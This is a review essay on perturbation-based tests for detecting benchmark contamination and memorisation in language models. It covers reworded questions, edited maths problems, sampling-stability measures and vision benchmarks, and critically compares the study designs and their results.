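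In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced tokens in 32-token prefixes from the Pile and measured how much of the next 32 tokens Pythia models still reproduced. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score fell by 0.6 for memorised passages and by 0.01 for the others. This difference does not establish that memorised text is more fragile, because passages counted as memorised only if they scored above 0.5, and the others started low and had much less room to fall. All of the passages were also members of the training data, so the result compares text that the models could recall with text that they could not. To isolate fragility, researchers would need to compare members and non-members that the model completes equally well before any changes.

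Djiré and colleagues also compared PEARL with the search for short prompts that Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed. Among 100 famous quotations, PEARL flagged 16 and the search flagged 15, with eight flagged by both. Two unrelated tests with these rates would share two or three by chance. The tests therefore seem to measure something in common, but each misses about half of the quotations that the other flags.

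For GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, they took 100 samples from each of several sources. They set the thresholds with LBPP, a set of programming problems published in July 2024, after the model's release. These are the numbers of samples that PEARL flagged:

| Source | α = 0.14 | α = 0.24 | α = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 60 | 30 | 23 |
| The Bible | 42 | 3 | 2 |
| *New York Times* articles | 5 | 1 | 0 |

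The result for HumanEval is the most convincing, because the controls are also Python problems. At the strictest threshold, the published list of flagged items contains 23 problems from HumanEval and two from LBPP ("less basic Python programming"). But LBPP's problems are harder by design. If GPT-4o completes them less well to begin with, their scores have less room to fall, and the threshold may be too low for easier problems.

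Thresholds based on program code give little information about the false alarm rate for the other two sources. The number of items flagged from the Bible drops from 42 to three when α rises from 0.14 to 0.24, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the threshold. Djiré and colleagues treat the flagged newspaper articles as supporting evidence that GPT-4o trained on them, but the only article still flagged at 0.24 is a list of video headlines, most of which appear twice in a row. A model could complete much of this list by copying what it has just read, and damage to the input would disrupt the copying.

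The results also depend on the task. When Djiré and colleagues repeated the experiment with summaries instead of completions, PEARL flagged only six of the samples it had flagged before. They suggest that a lightly damaged text still contains enough for GPT-4o to summarise it. PEARL therefore measures how much success at a particular task depends on the exact input.

### The same measure on code models

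Flipping bits can destroy information that a solver might need. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of programming tasks, instead used changes that a person would ignore. If the input was an English description, the researchers used BART, a model that can paraphrase text, to produce five versions, and ordered them by distance from the original. If the input was program code, they gave random new names to more and more of its variables, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. As in PEARL, the sensitivity was the largest fall in performance between neighbouring levels of change.

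The researchers tested eight open models with between 7 and 33 billion parameters on 19 datasets. The tasks were to write code, write tests, repair faulty programs, detect security weaknesses and summarise code. The scores varied widely:

| Task | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Summarising code | below 0.3 |
| Writing code | mostly below 0.4, but about 0.8 for StarCoder on APPS |
| Writing tests | 0.4 to 0.7 |
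| Repairing programs | 0.5 to 0.8 on most benchmarks |
| Detecting security weaknesses | from below 0.1 to above 0.8 |

Defects4J and CVEFixes, two benchmarks that researchers often suspect of having leaked, had unexpectedly low scores.

Djiré and colleagues call the measure "memorization advantage" and define it as the difference in performance between data a model has seen and data it has not. They did not measure that difference directly because they lacked complete information about what the models had seen. They acknowledge that a high score can also come from "knowledge gaps", where a model solves a problem in its usual form but fails on a variant because it never fully learned the underlying idea. For example, test-writing may produce higher scores than summarising because it is harder, even if there is no difference in memorisation.

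Comparing models on the same benchmark is more informative, since they all face the same problems and edits. StarCoder's sensitivity score on APPS, a large collection of programming problems, was far above those of the other models. The researchers' description of StarCoder lists APPS among its training data, which fits the hypothesis. But it also lists CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, where StarCoder's score was well below its score on APPS. Training on a dataset therefore did not reliably produce a high score.

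### Rewording questions without changing their answers

For a multiple-choice benchmark, the simplest approach is to reword every question, keep the answer options, and see whether accuracy falls. *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test called C-BOD (Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector). For example, one question was reworded from "The coronal suture joins the?" to "The coronal suture connects which bones?".

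A language model writes the new versions. The tester then counts b, the questions that the tested model answers correctly only in the original wording, and c, those it answers correctly only in the new wording. Questions that it gets right or wrong in both versions say nothing about the effect of wording. If wording made no systematic difference, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, measures the imbalance:

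$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

For example, if b = 120 and c = 80, the statistic is 1,600/200 = 8. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so C-BOD would report overfitting. If b = 105 and c = 95, the statistic is 0.5, so C-BOD would not report overfitting.

Cohen-Inger and colleagues reworded the roughly 14,000 test questions of MMLU twice, once with Claude 3.5 Haiku and once with DeepSeek 3. Another model checked that each question kept its meaning, and people reviewed about a fifth of them. Of 27 open models, 22 did significantly worse on Claude's versions and 20 on DeepSeek's. Relative to each model's original score, the average drop with Claude's versions was 2.15%, or 2.75% among the models with a significant drop. All five GPT models tested also did worse, by 2.44% to 3.46% of their original scores. GPT-5-mini fell from 90.56% correct to 88.35%.

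With so many questions, even a very small drop can be statistically significant. If 1,000 answers change between right and wrong, a net loss of 62 is enough, which is about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU. The test can show that wording affects accuracy, but not that the effect is large or that memorisation causes it.

Some of the rewordings probably also made the questions harder. In one published multiple-choice example, "is NOT a characteristic of bacteria" became "fails to represent a defining trait" of bacteria. The new wording makes the negative easier to miss, and a defining trait is narrower than a characteristic. In another example, "7 divided by the reciprocal of the larger integer" became "seven divided by the larger integer", which is a different calculation and therefore a different question, even if the answer key stays the same.

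Larger and more accurate models tended to lose more accuracy when the questions were reworded. Cohen-Inger and colleagues take this as a sign that those models rely more heavily on the benchmark's phrasing. But a model that mostly guesses among four options has little accuracy to lose. The smallest Llama model answered 28% of the original questions correctly, barely above chance, and its score hardly changed.

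Rewording a benchmark that the models have not memorised would show how much rewording alone lowers their scores. Cohen-Inger and colleagues come close to this with GPQA, a newer set of difficult science questions that they believe has had less influence on training. If memorisation caused most of the drop on MMLU, we would expect a smaller drop on GPQA, but for several models it was larger. Gemma 2B lost 0.8 percentage points on MMLU and 5.1 on GPQA, and Llama 3B lost 0.6 and 3.3. Qwen 4B lost slightly less on GPQA than on MMLU. A different model reworded the GPQA questions, but by an automatic measure of similarity they stayed closer to their originals than the reworded MMLU questions did. GPQA has only 546 questions, so the individual figures are uncertain. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that a drop after rewording is a sign of memorisation in particular.

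Cohen-Inger and colleagues are looking for something broader, a dependence on a benchmark's patterns that can exist without memory of any one question. For example, a model might have learned from other exams how questions with "NOT" usually work, which we would not count as memorisation of the test item. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two 7-billion-parameter models scored lower on reworded school science questions, and likewise mentions both contamination and reliance on surface patterns as explanations.

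The count c is a further clue, because memory of the original wording does not explain why a model would answer a question correctly only after it is reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording changes answers in both directions, and concludes that memorisation and contamination cannot be the only causes. Cohen-Inger and colleagues' tables give the net loss for each model but not b and c separately. GPT-5-mini's net loss of 310 questions could mean that 330 answers got worse and 20 got better, or that 1,310 got worse and 1,000 got better. In the second case, most of the changes would reflect general instability that has little to do with the original wording.

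## How do tests work that expect memorised items to react less to changes?

Other perturbation tests assume the opposite, that a model keeps giving a stored answer when the tester changes the question or randomly samples several responses.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) stated the idea for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It predicted that "data points that exhibit high robustness are training data points", where robustness means that the classifier still assigns the same category after the input is altered. A classifier divides the possible inputs into regions, one for each category. Training examples tend to lie further from the borders, so a small alteration is less likely to move them into another region.

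*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same claim about language models, saying that their predictions for non-members are "more easily altered by input perturbations". It needs a different measure because a language model produces text rather than a category. The tester gives the model a prefix and several altered copies of it, for example with 15% of the words swapped with their neighbours, and compares each continuation with the text that actually follows the prefix. Continuations that stay close to that text despite the alterations suggest that it was in the training data. PEARL measures nearly the same thing but treats a sharp fall in similarity as the sign of memorisation.

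### Changing the correct answer

A tester can edit a benchmark question so that a different answer is correct, for example by replacing $2^{24}$ with $2^{36}$. A model that counts divisors will then give the new answer, 8, however confident it is. Replacing $2^{24}$ with $2^{30}$ would not distinguish this model from one that recalls the original answer, because 30 has as many divisors as 24 and the answer is still 7.

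Even $2^{36}$ is not ideal, since a solver who overlooks one divisor also gets 7, the original answer. With $2^{60}$ the correct answer is 11, and a small slip is unlikely to produce 7. Other wrong answers are weak evidence of memorisation. For example, a model that answers 9 for $2^{36}$ has probably forgotten to exclude n = 1. Testers should therefore count how often the original answer returns, as well as how much accuracy falls.

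A model can also reach the old answer by using the old method. If the tester writes $4^{24}$, the old method of counting divisors of the exponent still gives 7, but $4^{24}$ equals $2^{48}$, so the correct answer is 9. A model that replies "7" may remember this problem's answer, or it may have learned the method from hundreds of other problems and applied it where it fails. The second is a mistake, but not memorisation of the item.

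### Competition problems with new answers

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made both kinds of edit to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple edit of each problem, which the original method still solves, and a hard edit, which it does not. They changed as little of the text as possible and made sure that both edits had new answers. These are the results for seven of the 18 models, in per cent:

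| Model | Correct: original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Errors that repeat the old answer: simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 0 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 8.0 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
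| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Every model did much worse on the hard edits, but those problems are designed to be harder, so the drop alone is poor evidence of memorisation. The simple edits are the fairer test, and o1-mini's score did not drop on them.

When models repeated an old answer, they rarely recited a solution. Huang and colleagues found only one case, from a small Gemma model, in which the responses to the original and edited problems were identical. More often the model overlooked the changed condition. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the edited version, the three present in a set order and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third, which lowers the probability to 1/36.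 Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 further attempts, so a single attempt can miss such an error or exaggerate how often it occurs.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and estimate that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors on the hard edits and 25% of Claude's. These estimates include errors where a model blindly applied a method it learned in training, so they cover much more than memory of particular items.

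The results of the simple edits are a better clue to memorisation. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's training split and 115 from its test split. After the simple edits, MetaMath's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training-split problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test-split problems. Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern, but milder. If the edits had just made the problems harder, accuracy should have fallen on both splits. MetaMath's success on the training-split problems evidently depended on having been trained on them or close copies.

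Yet MetaMath gave the old answer only 13 times across all 279 simple edits, while its correct answers on the training split dropped from 53 to 12, a net loss of 41. MetaMath must therefore have given a different wrong answer to at least 28 of the lost problems. A model can rely on a memorised solution and still give a new wrong answer when a number changes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gave the old answer to only six of the 279 simple edits, although its base version can complete more than half of MATH-500 word for word. A repeated old answer is good evidence of recitation, but its absence is only weak evidence against memorisation.

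### Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with much easier questions. Its benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems in Chinese, most of them classic puzzles at primary-school level. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the edited version, they drive in opposite directions and never meet. Each edited problem differs from its original by as few words as possible but needs a completely different solution.

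Scores fell far more than on MATH-Perturb. On the text problems, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7% and OpenAI's o1 from 86.1% to 29.9%. The average drop was 52.0 percentage points on text and 35.2 on images.

A model might take the altered word for a typing error and answer the question the user probably meant. To check this, the researchers told the models that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. This raised o1's score on the edited problems to 41.0%, but scores on text still fell by an average of 46.9 points.

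A general habit of assuming that questions have answers would explain some of the loss without any memory of the puzzles. Thirty-two of the edited text problems have no solution, and o1 recognised this in only 13.8% of its attempts. The habit can't explain all of the loss, since o1's scores imply that it got only about 34% of the other 126 edited problems right.

Yan and colleagues infer recitation from the drop in accuracy, not from a count of how often models repeat the old answer. Even a count would not settle whether a model had memorised this particular puzzle. Many textbooks contain puzzles about two approaching vehicles, so a model trained without this one would probably still answer "2.3 hours". The experiment is good evidence that models follow familiar templates, but weaker evidence that they memorised individual items.

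On the image problems, many of which use famous optical illusions, GPT-4.5 fell from 91.2% to 17.9%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 63.2% to 38.2%. The researchers read the responses and found that the OpenAI models were much more likely to identify the illusion behind the picture. A model that names the illusion and then gives the standard answer to a question about something else has recognised the original, but it may have learned about the illusion from an encyclopaedia rather than from a test.

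### Changing the picture and keeping the question

In these studies, nobody knew for certain what the models had seen. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* by deliberately contaminating models. They fine-tuned vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, on the test questions of visual benchmarks.

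One such test keeps the question and the answer options but changes the picture. For a photograph of a road with the question "What is the speed limit on this road?", a new answer is picked at random from the options. GPT-4o then describes a picture in which that answer would be correct, and an image generator draws it, following the outlines of the original. People remove any picture that does not clearly support the new answer, which left 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, a benchmark of everyday scenes. A model that has memorised the link between the scene and the old answer should fail on the new picture.

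The largest reported drop in score came from real photographs instead of generated ones. NaturalBench contains pairs of photographs of the same scene under different conditions. Park and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model, on one photograph from each pair and tested it on the other. After three passes through the data, it scored 98.6% on the photographs it had trained on and 53.1% on their partners, a drop of 45.58 percentage points. The uncontaminated model scored 65.6% on the first set and 65.9% on the partners.

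Clean models improved on generated pictures. The original LLaVA rose from 37.8% to 69.3% on MMStar, another visual benchmark, because the new pictures often show the decisive detail more clearly. Contaminated versions of LLaVA lost between 8 and 16 points, and contaminated versions of a second model, Qwen2-VL-7B, lost up to 43. The test also detected contamination when the models had trained on reworded questions, a case that a completion test could easily miss.

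Park and colleagues flag a model if its accuracy falls at all, so a tester doesn't need a clean version for comparison. But this rule can miss contamination when the new pictures are easier. A contaminated model might gain 5 points where a clean one would have gained 31, and it would not be flagged because its accuracy rose.

Repeated training on a small benchmark may damage a model's general ability to read pictures, which would also lower its score on the new ones. Fine-tuning a model for just as long on a different benchmark would measure this effect. The result also came from heavy contamination. When the researchers mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 other training examples and trained for one pass, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points after the edit, a net loss of eight questions out of 440, while the clean model gained 4.3 points. The leak had not raised the score on the original questions,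 so there was little inflation to detect.

### Sampling the same question many times

A tester can also leave the question unchanged and vary only the sampling. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proposed such a test, CDD (contamination detection via output distribution), in *Generalization or Memorization*. They assume that training on an item concentrates the model's probability on one output, so that repeated samples are nearly the same.

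The tester asks for a solution once with greedy decoding and then 50 times with sampling at a temperature of 0.8. If $s_0$ is the greedy output and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the samples, the score is

$$\mathrm{Peak} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : \mathrm{ED}(s_i, s_0) \le 0.05\,l\,\}$$

where ED is the edit distance in tokens, l is the length of the longest sample, capped at 100 tokens, and # counts the samples that satisfy the condition. Suppose the longest solution to the problem about $2^{24}$ has 60 tokens. A sample then counts as close if it differs from the greedy output by at most three tokens. If 20 of the 50 samples are that close, the score is 0.4.

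Dong and colleagues flag an item if its score exceeds 0.01. With 50 samples, a single sample close to the greedy output gives a score of 0.02, so an item is flagged if any sample nearly repeats that output. The test therefore needs long outputs. If the tester asked only for the final answer, any competent model would give the same reply, such as "7", nearly every time.

The test compares the samples with the greedy output rather than the published solution because the training data may have contained a different solution to the same problem. In that case, the samples would be close to one another but not to the published text.

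Dong and colleagues tested CDD by fine-tuning four models on HumanEval or GSM8k, sometimes with the items reworded and given different solutions. CDD reached an AUROC of 76.1% on code and 84.6% on maths problems. The best of the other methods, which included perplexity, reached 57.1% and 69.9%.

The design favours CDD in one respect. The contaminated outputs came from fine-tuned models, while the clean ones came from the same models before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on solutions in a uniform style can make a model's outputs more alike even on problems it has not seen. A stricter test would compare the same fine-tuned model's outputs on seen and unseen problems.

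### Contamination that leaves the outputs varied

Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, made that comparison with small Pythia models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In the main experiment, Sela fine-tuned each model on 300 GSM8k problems plus up to ten copies of 100 others, and kept 100 more as non-members. Some runs trained all the parameters. Others used LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. These are the percentages of problems that CDD and perplexity classified correctly for the largest model after three passes through the data, where 50% is chance:

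| Parameters trained | CDD: 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | Perplexity: 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million (LoRA) | 50 | 50 | 51 | 58 | 63 | 78 |
| 25 million (LoRA) | 50 | 59 | 92 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| 405 million (all) | 50 | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

CDD works well only when the training data is heavily repeated and the training can change enough of the model. When the training data contains only one copy of each problem, CDD performs at chance in every row of the table, while perplexity perfectly separates seen from unseen problems if all parameters are trained. Sela chose CDD's threshold after seeing the results, to give it the best possible accuracy, and also varied the temperature, the number of samples and the 5% limit, but CDD still failed in the same cases.

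In one GSM8k problem, Martha has 18 crayons, loses half and buys 20 more, so she ends up with 29. After training on ten copies, the fully trained model reproduced the published solution word for word, with both greedy decoding and sampling. The model with 0.8 million trained parameters had learned the layout of GSM8k solutions, but it answered 42 with greedy decoding and 38 in a sample.

Sela describes the second model as contaminated without having memorised the example, which is true of verbatim memorisation. In the counterfactual sense, the lower perplexity on repeated problems shows that training on them affected the model, though not enough to fix the output. CDD detects only memorisation strong enough to do that. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test, since a model that has seen Martha's problem 30 times and still answers 42 has gained nothing from it on the benchmark.

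Sela attributes CDD's earlier success with 7-billion-parameter models to the absolute number of parameters that LoRA trains in them, which is in the millions even at a low setting. But that explanation doesn't fit the figures well, and the size of the whole model seems to matter too. CDD stayed at chance for the 160-million-parameter model when all of its parameters were trained, yet worked for the 410-million-parameter model when only 25 million were.

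A larger model does not guarantee that CDD works, however. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on rewritten versions of test questions. When they trained all parameters for one pass, CDD's AUROC was between 49% and 52%. The rewriting could replace the names, the setting and even the numbers, which made the models less likely to converge on one text. Liang and colleagues expect contamination to make a model's samples differ more, the reverse of what CDD assumes, because they think a contaminated model alternates between recall and free writing. Their test measures how much the probabilities of the least likely tokens vary between samples, and its AUROC was 67% to 77% in the same experiments.

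### Confident solvers are stable too

A model may give nearly the same output every time because it can solve the problem. Dong and colleagues argue that close repetition is improbable without memorisation, and illustrate this with a model that gives each token a probability of 95%. It would reproduce a particular 100-token text about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per token, the figure is 37%. A strong model writing out a routine calculation may well assign probabilities that high on a problem that was not in its training data.

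Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to settle into one narrow line of reasoning, because it rewards whatever reasoning leads to correct answers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, point out that this can happen even on problems absent from that training. They therefore try to move the model off its first line of reasoning by showing it its own solution and asking for a different one. They then compare the entropy of the two solutions, a measure of how uncertain the model is at each token. If the pattern of uncertainty barely changes, they treat the problem as one the model saw in training.

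Averaged over four sets of problems, this method reached an AUROC of 70% for one model and 64% for another, compared with 51% and 50% for CDD. Two of the sets were AIME competitions, with only 15 seen and 15 unseen problems each. A weaker form of the objection also still applies, because some problems have only one natural solution, and a model may fail to find another for that reason rather than because it memorised the problem.

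Dong and colleagues addressed the objection when they applied CDD to ChatGPT. They tightened the rule to count only identical outputs and to require more than a fifth of the samples to match. For the November 2023 version, the stricter rule flagged 41.5% of the HumanEval problems and none of 90 problems that appeared on the programming site Codeforces after the model's training data ended. But ChatGPT solved 72.5% of the HumanEval problems and only 7.9% of the Codeforces problems, so the results on the new problems cannot show how ChatGPT behaves when it is confident.

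Dong and colleagues also rewrote HumanEval, changing the function names and examples and translating the descriptions into German, French and Chinese. The share of problems flagged fell by almost three quarters, to 11.0%, and the share ChatGPT solved fell by about a third, to 46.8%. This suggests that much of the uniformity came from the familiar text, but it is not conclusive, because a model's wording can become much more varied while most of its answers remain correct.

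A better control would be new problems that the model solves as reliably as the old ones, with solutions of similar length. Editing old problems so that their answers change can produce these. If a model's solutions for $2^{60}$ are correct and as uniform as its solutions for $2^{24}$, confidence is enough to explain both. If it solves both equally often but only its solutions for $2^{24}$ are nearly identical, memory is the better explanation.

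## When does memorisation make a model more sensitive, and when less?

A model that has memorised the solution to the problem about $2^{24}$ may recite it unchanged when a tester replaces $2^{24}$ with $2^{60}$. Memorisation then makes the model less sensitive if the tester compares output texts, but more sensitive if the tester counts correct answers, because the recited solution is right before the edit and wrong after it.

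The two assumptions behind perturbation tests therefore conflict only when testers apply them to the same measurement and the same kind of edit. The prediction depends on what the tester measures, whether the edit changes the correct answer, how large the edit is and where it falls. These are the changes to expect if the edit does not make the question harder:

| What the tester measures | Edit | Item answered from memory | Item answered by skill |
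|---|---|---|---|
| Output text | Small, changes the correct answer | Hardly changes | Changes to fit the new question |
| Accuracy | Small, changes the correct answer | Falls | Hardly changes |
| Accuracy | Small, keeps the correct answer | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Accuracy | Large enough to stop recall | Falls suddenly | Falls gradually, if at all |
| Loss on the edited text | One word replaced by a synonym | Rises a lot | Rises a little |

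Place matters because a one-word edit can act like a large one if recall depends on that word.

A single text can show both a sharp rise in loss and stable recall. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, inserted a full stop after every ten words of speeches that Pythia 1B had memorised. The model still predicted nearly every word correctly, except those directly after a full stop. Before the edit, it predicted "blood" after "tears and" with certainty, but with a full stop in between, it gave "blood" and "sweat" equal probability. Neighbourhood comparison detects this local damage because it includes the altered words in the loss, while a test that scores only later text could miss it.

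### The region around a memorised prompt

Most of these results make sense if the model returns the stored output for any prompt similar enough to the one it saw in training. Small edits then change little. After larger edits, the model has to rely on skill, and if it has none for this item, its performance collapses. A graph of performance against edit size would be flat at first and then fall steeply. Tests that treat stability as a sign of memorisation rely on the flat part, while PEARL relies on the steep part. CDD stays at an edit size of zero because it varies only the sampling.

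*Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (Pham, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) measured such regions in language diffusion models. These models start from a text containing random tokens and repair it in steps, rather than writing from left to right. The researchers corrupted training texts and unseen texts to varying degrees and counted how many of the original tokens the model restored. Models trained on little data restored their training texts almost perfectly but failed on unseen ones. With more training data, the regions around training texts shrank and those around unseen texts grew, until the model restored both equally well. At that point, stability can no longer show whether a text was in the training data. Ordinary language models may behave differently, but the same problem arises whenever a model handles unseen items as well as familiar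 ones.

Two experiments on ordinary language models seem to disagree about whether memorised passages are fragile. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, replaced one token at a time in 50-token prefixes and measured how much of GPT-Neo 125M's continuation stayed the same. On average, the continuations of memorised passages changed less than those of other passages. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found in *Beyond Frequency* that memorised passages lost far more of their score than others.

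The edits differed greatly in size. Zhang and colleagues' result comes from replacing 30 of the 32 tokens in the prefix, which leaves almost nothing to identify the passage. The measures also differed. Zhang and colleagues' non-memorised passages started with low scores that could barely fall, whereas Stoehr and colleagues measured changes in the model's own continuation, which gives memorised and non-memorised passages the same room to change. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that a non-memorised continuation is easily replaced by an equally likely alternative. But some of their memorised passages are website boilerplate, and one prefix already contains the sentence that the model has to complete. Testing unseen passages that the model continues with equal confidence would show how much of the memorised passages' stability comes from predictability.

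Zhang and colleagues attribute fragility to low redundancy, meaning that little of a text can be inferred from the rest. When they altered 16 of the 32 prefix tokens, Pythia 12B's score fell by 0.16 for low-redundancy passages and by 0.08 for high-redundancy ones. They classed about 79% of memorised passages as low-redundancy. These labels may be reversed, although it makes sense that repetition would protect a text against damage. The published redundancy values are around 4, but the printed formula cannot give a value above 2. Values around 4 would fit the entropy of a 32-token prefix, which is high for varied text and low for repetitive text. The paper's abstract also states that more redundant content is more fragile, which contradicts the main text.

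A tester needs edits of several sizes to see the whole curve. In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write ten rewordings of each question in four benchmarks that ask models to turn questions into database queries. They ranked the rewordings by how far their grammatical structure was from the original and tested six models. They took unusual stability at small distances, followed by a sharp decline, as a sign of contamination.

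On SParC, released in June 2019, accuracy held up for the three closest rewordings and fell from the fourth onwards. On CoSQL, released four months later, the fall began around the sixth. On BIRD, from 2023, accuracy hardly changed at any distance. On Spider, from 2018, which Safarzadeh and colleagues most suspected of contamination, accuracy fell from the first rewording, and every model had lost more than 10 points by the most distant ones. Spider therefore shows strong sensitivity but lacks the flat part of the curve that their definition requires. More distant rewordings may also be harder to understand, and the benchmarks differ in more than their age. The curves are consistent with memorisation, but establishing it would require unseen questions of each type.

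Opoku and Banahene (2026) provide firmer evidence in *CleanScore* because they planted the contamination themselves. They fine-tuned four models on 100 GSM8K questions and repeated this with four random seeds. Compared with questions they had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on answer-preserving rewordings the models had never seen. About three quarters of the benefit therefore survived rewording, though with wide uncertainty (50% to 113%). A tester who compared the original wording with the rewordings would have seen only a 6-point difference. For accuracy, much of the rewording that testers use may therefore fall inside the region.

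The region may also be wider for items that occur many times in the training data. Djiré and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the surprisingly low sensitivity of Defects4J and CVEFixes. Heavy duplication may have taught the models to tolerate more noise, so that the sudden drop would occur only with larger edits than those tested. Low sensitivity could then mean either no memorisation or very strong memorisation. Larger edits could distinguish the two, provided that they left the problem solvable.

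### Where the edit falls

An older experiment on machine translation shows how much position can matter. Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, trained a model to translate English into German. They counted a training sentence as memorised if the model produced its complete stored translation from at most the first three quarters of the sentence. Among 100,000 sentences that occurred once in the training data, 174 met this test. The researchers then replaced one word at a time with another that fitted the context. These are the percentages of edits that left the memorised translation unchanged:

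| Occurrences in the training data | Edit after the part needed for recall | Edit within that part | Edit to the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2 | 17.6 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 62.8 | 11.7 | 5.0 |

In one training example, the German for "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" was "Warum in Peru studieren?", which omits the courses. The model gave the same translation when the ending became "Summer Courses". When the first word became "You", it translated the whole sentence, including the Spanish courses.

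Raunak and Menezes chose sentences whose endings the model did not need, so edits to the endings were bound to matter less. This explains part of the difference between positions. The second row gives mixed support to the idea that duplication widens the region. Sentences that occurred twice were more stable when the edit came late, but less stable when it came early.

Stoehr and colleagues found that, on average, the closer a replaced prefix token was to the continuation, the more the language model's continuation changed. But there were exceptions, such as a passage in which replacing the single word "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation, cut the match from 50 tokens to five. They traced much of this effect to a part of the model that attends mainly to rare words. A tester who alters words at random may therefore get very different results for the same item, and should average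 over several positions.

The text before an item matters as well. *Apertus* cites earlier research in which recall was strongest for text at the very start of the model's input and faded as the text moved further in. Slonski's results suggest that distance from the start is not the whole explanation. These are the average losses on memorised speeches:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
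| "Here is a random text" added in front | 0.15 |
| Five other, non-memorised speeches added in front | 0.17 |
| Speech placed in the middle of a random book | 0.66 |
| Five reworded copies of the speech added in front | 0.92 |
| Five reworded copies added in front, and the speech itself reworded | 1.26 |

Putting five other speeches before the memorised one moves it much further from the start but hardly raises the loss. Adding reworded copies of the speech raises the loss far more, even when the speech itself is intact. Slonski's explanation is that the model starts copying from the nearby versions instead of relying on memory. Non-memorised speeches given the treatment in the last row had a loss of 1.7, so some memory of the memorised speech seems to survive even that treatment.

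Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, applied three published methods for removing memorised passages from GPT-Neo 125M, then looked for prompts that could still make the model reproduce the passages when the original prompts no longer did. They tried about 1,000 variants of each 50-token prompt, which either started or ended at a different point in the passage or replaced a word with a similar one. With these variants, the longest match grew by 10 to 15 tokens on average. For two of the methods, the share of passages that the model reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%.

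This shows that many different prompts can lead to the same stored text. It does not show that a model can usually still recall memorised text after the prompt is edited, because the researchers compared the best of 1,000 variants with one original prompt, which the removal methods had targeted. Some of the shifted prompts also included up to 20 tokens of the remainder of the text.

In other experiments, Huang and colleagues replaced parts of a model's internal state while it recited a passage. They found that recall depended on states spread over many tokens, which represented something closer to meaning than to exact wording. This would explain why replacing a word with a synonym can leave recall intact. It also means that the number of altered letters or words only roughly indicates how different the edited prompt is, to the model, from the memorised one.

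### Other causes of sensitivity

An edit may make a question harder or garble it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed a clear case in HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the best ending for a short text. Models that had not trained on the test scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version, as large a drop as in deliberately contaminated models. To correct for this, Xiao and Cheng subtracted the clean base model's drop from each contaminated model's. Across four benchmarks, the remaining drop averaged 18.7 points for models fine-tuned on the original test. For two models fine-tuned only on the legitimate training questions, it was about −1 point.

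Models fine-tuned on the reworded test had a corrected drop of −9.1 points, meaning they did relatively better on the rewording. This fits the idea of a region centred on the wording the model trained on, whether or not the tester regards that wording as the original.

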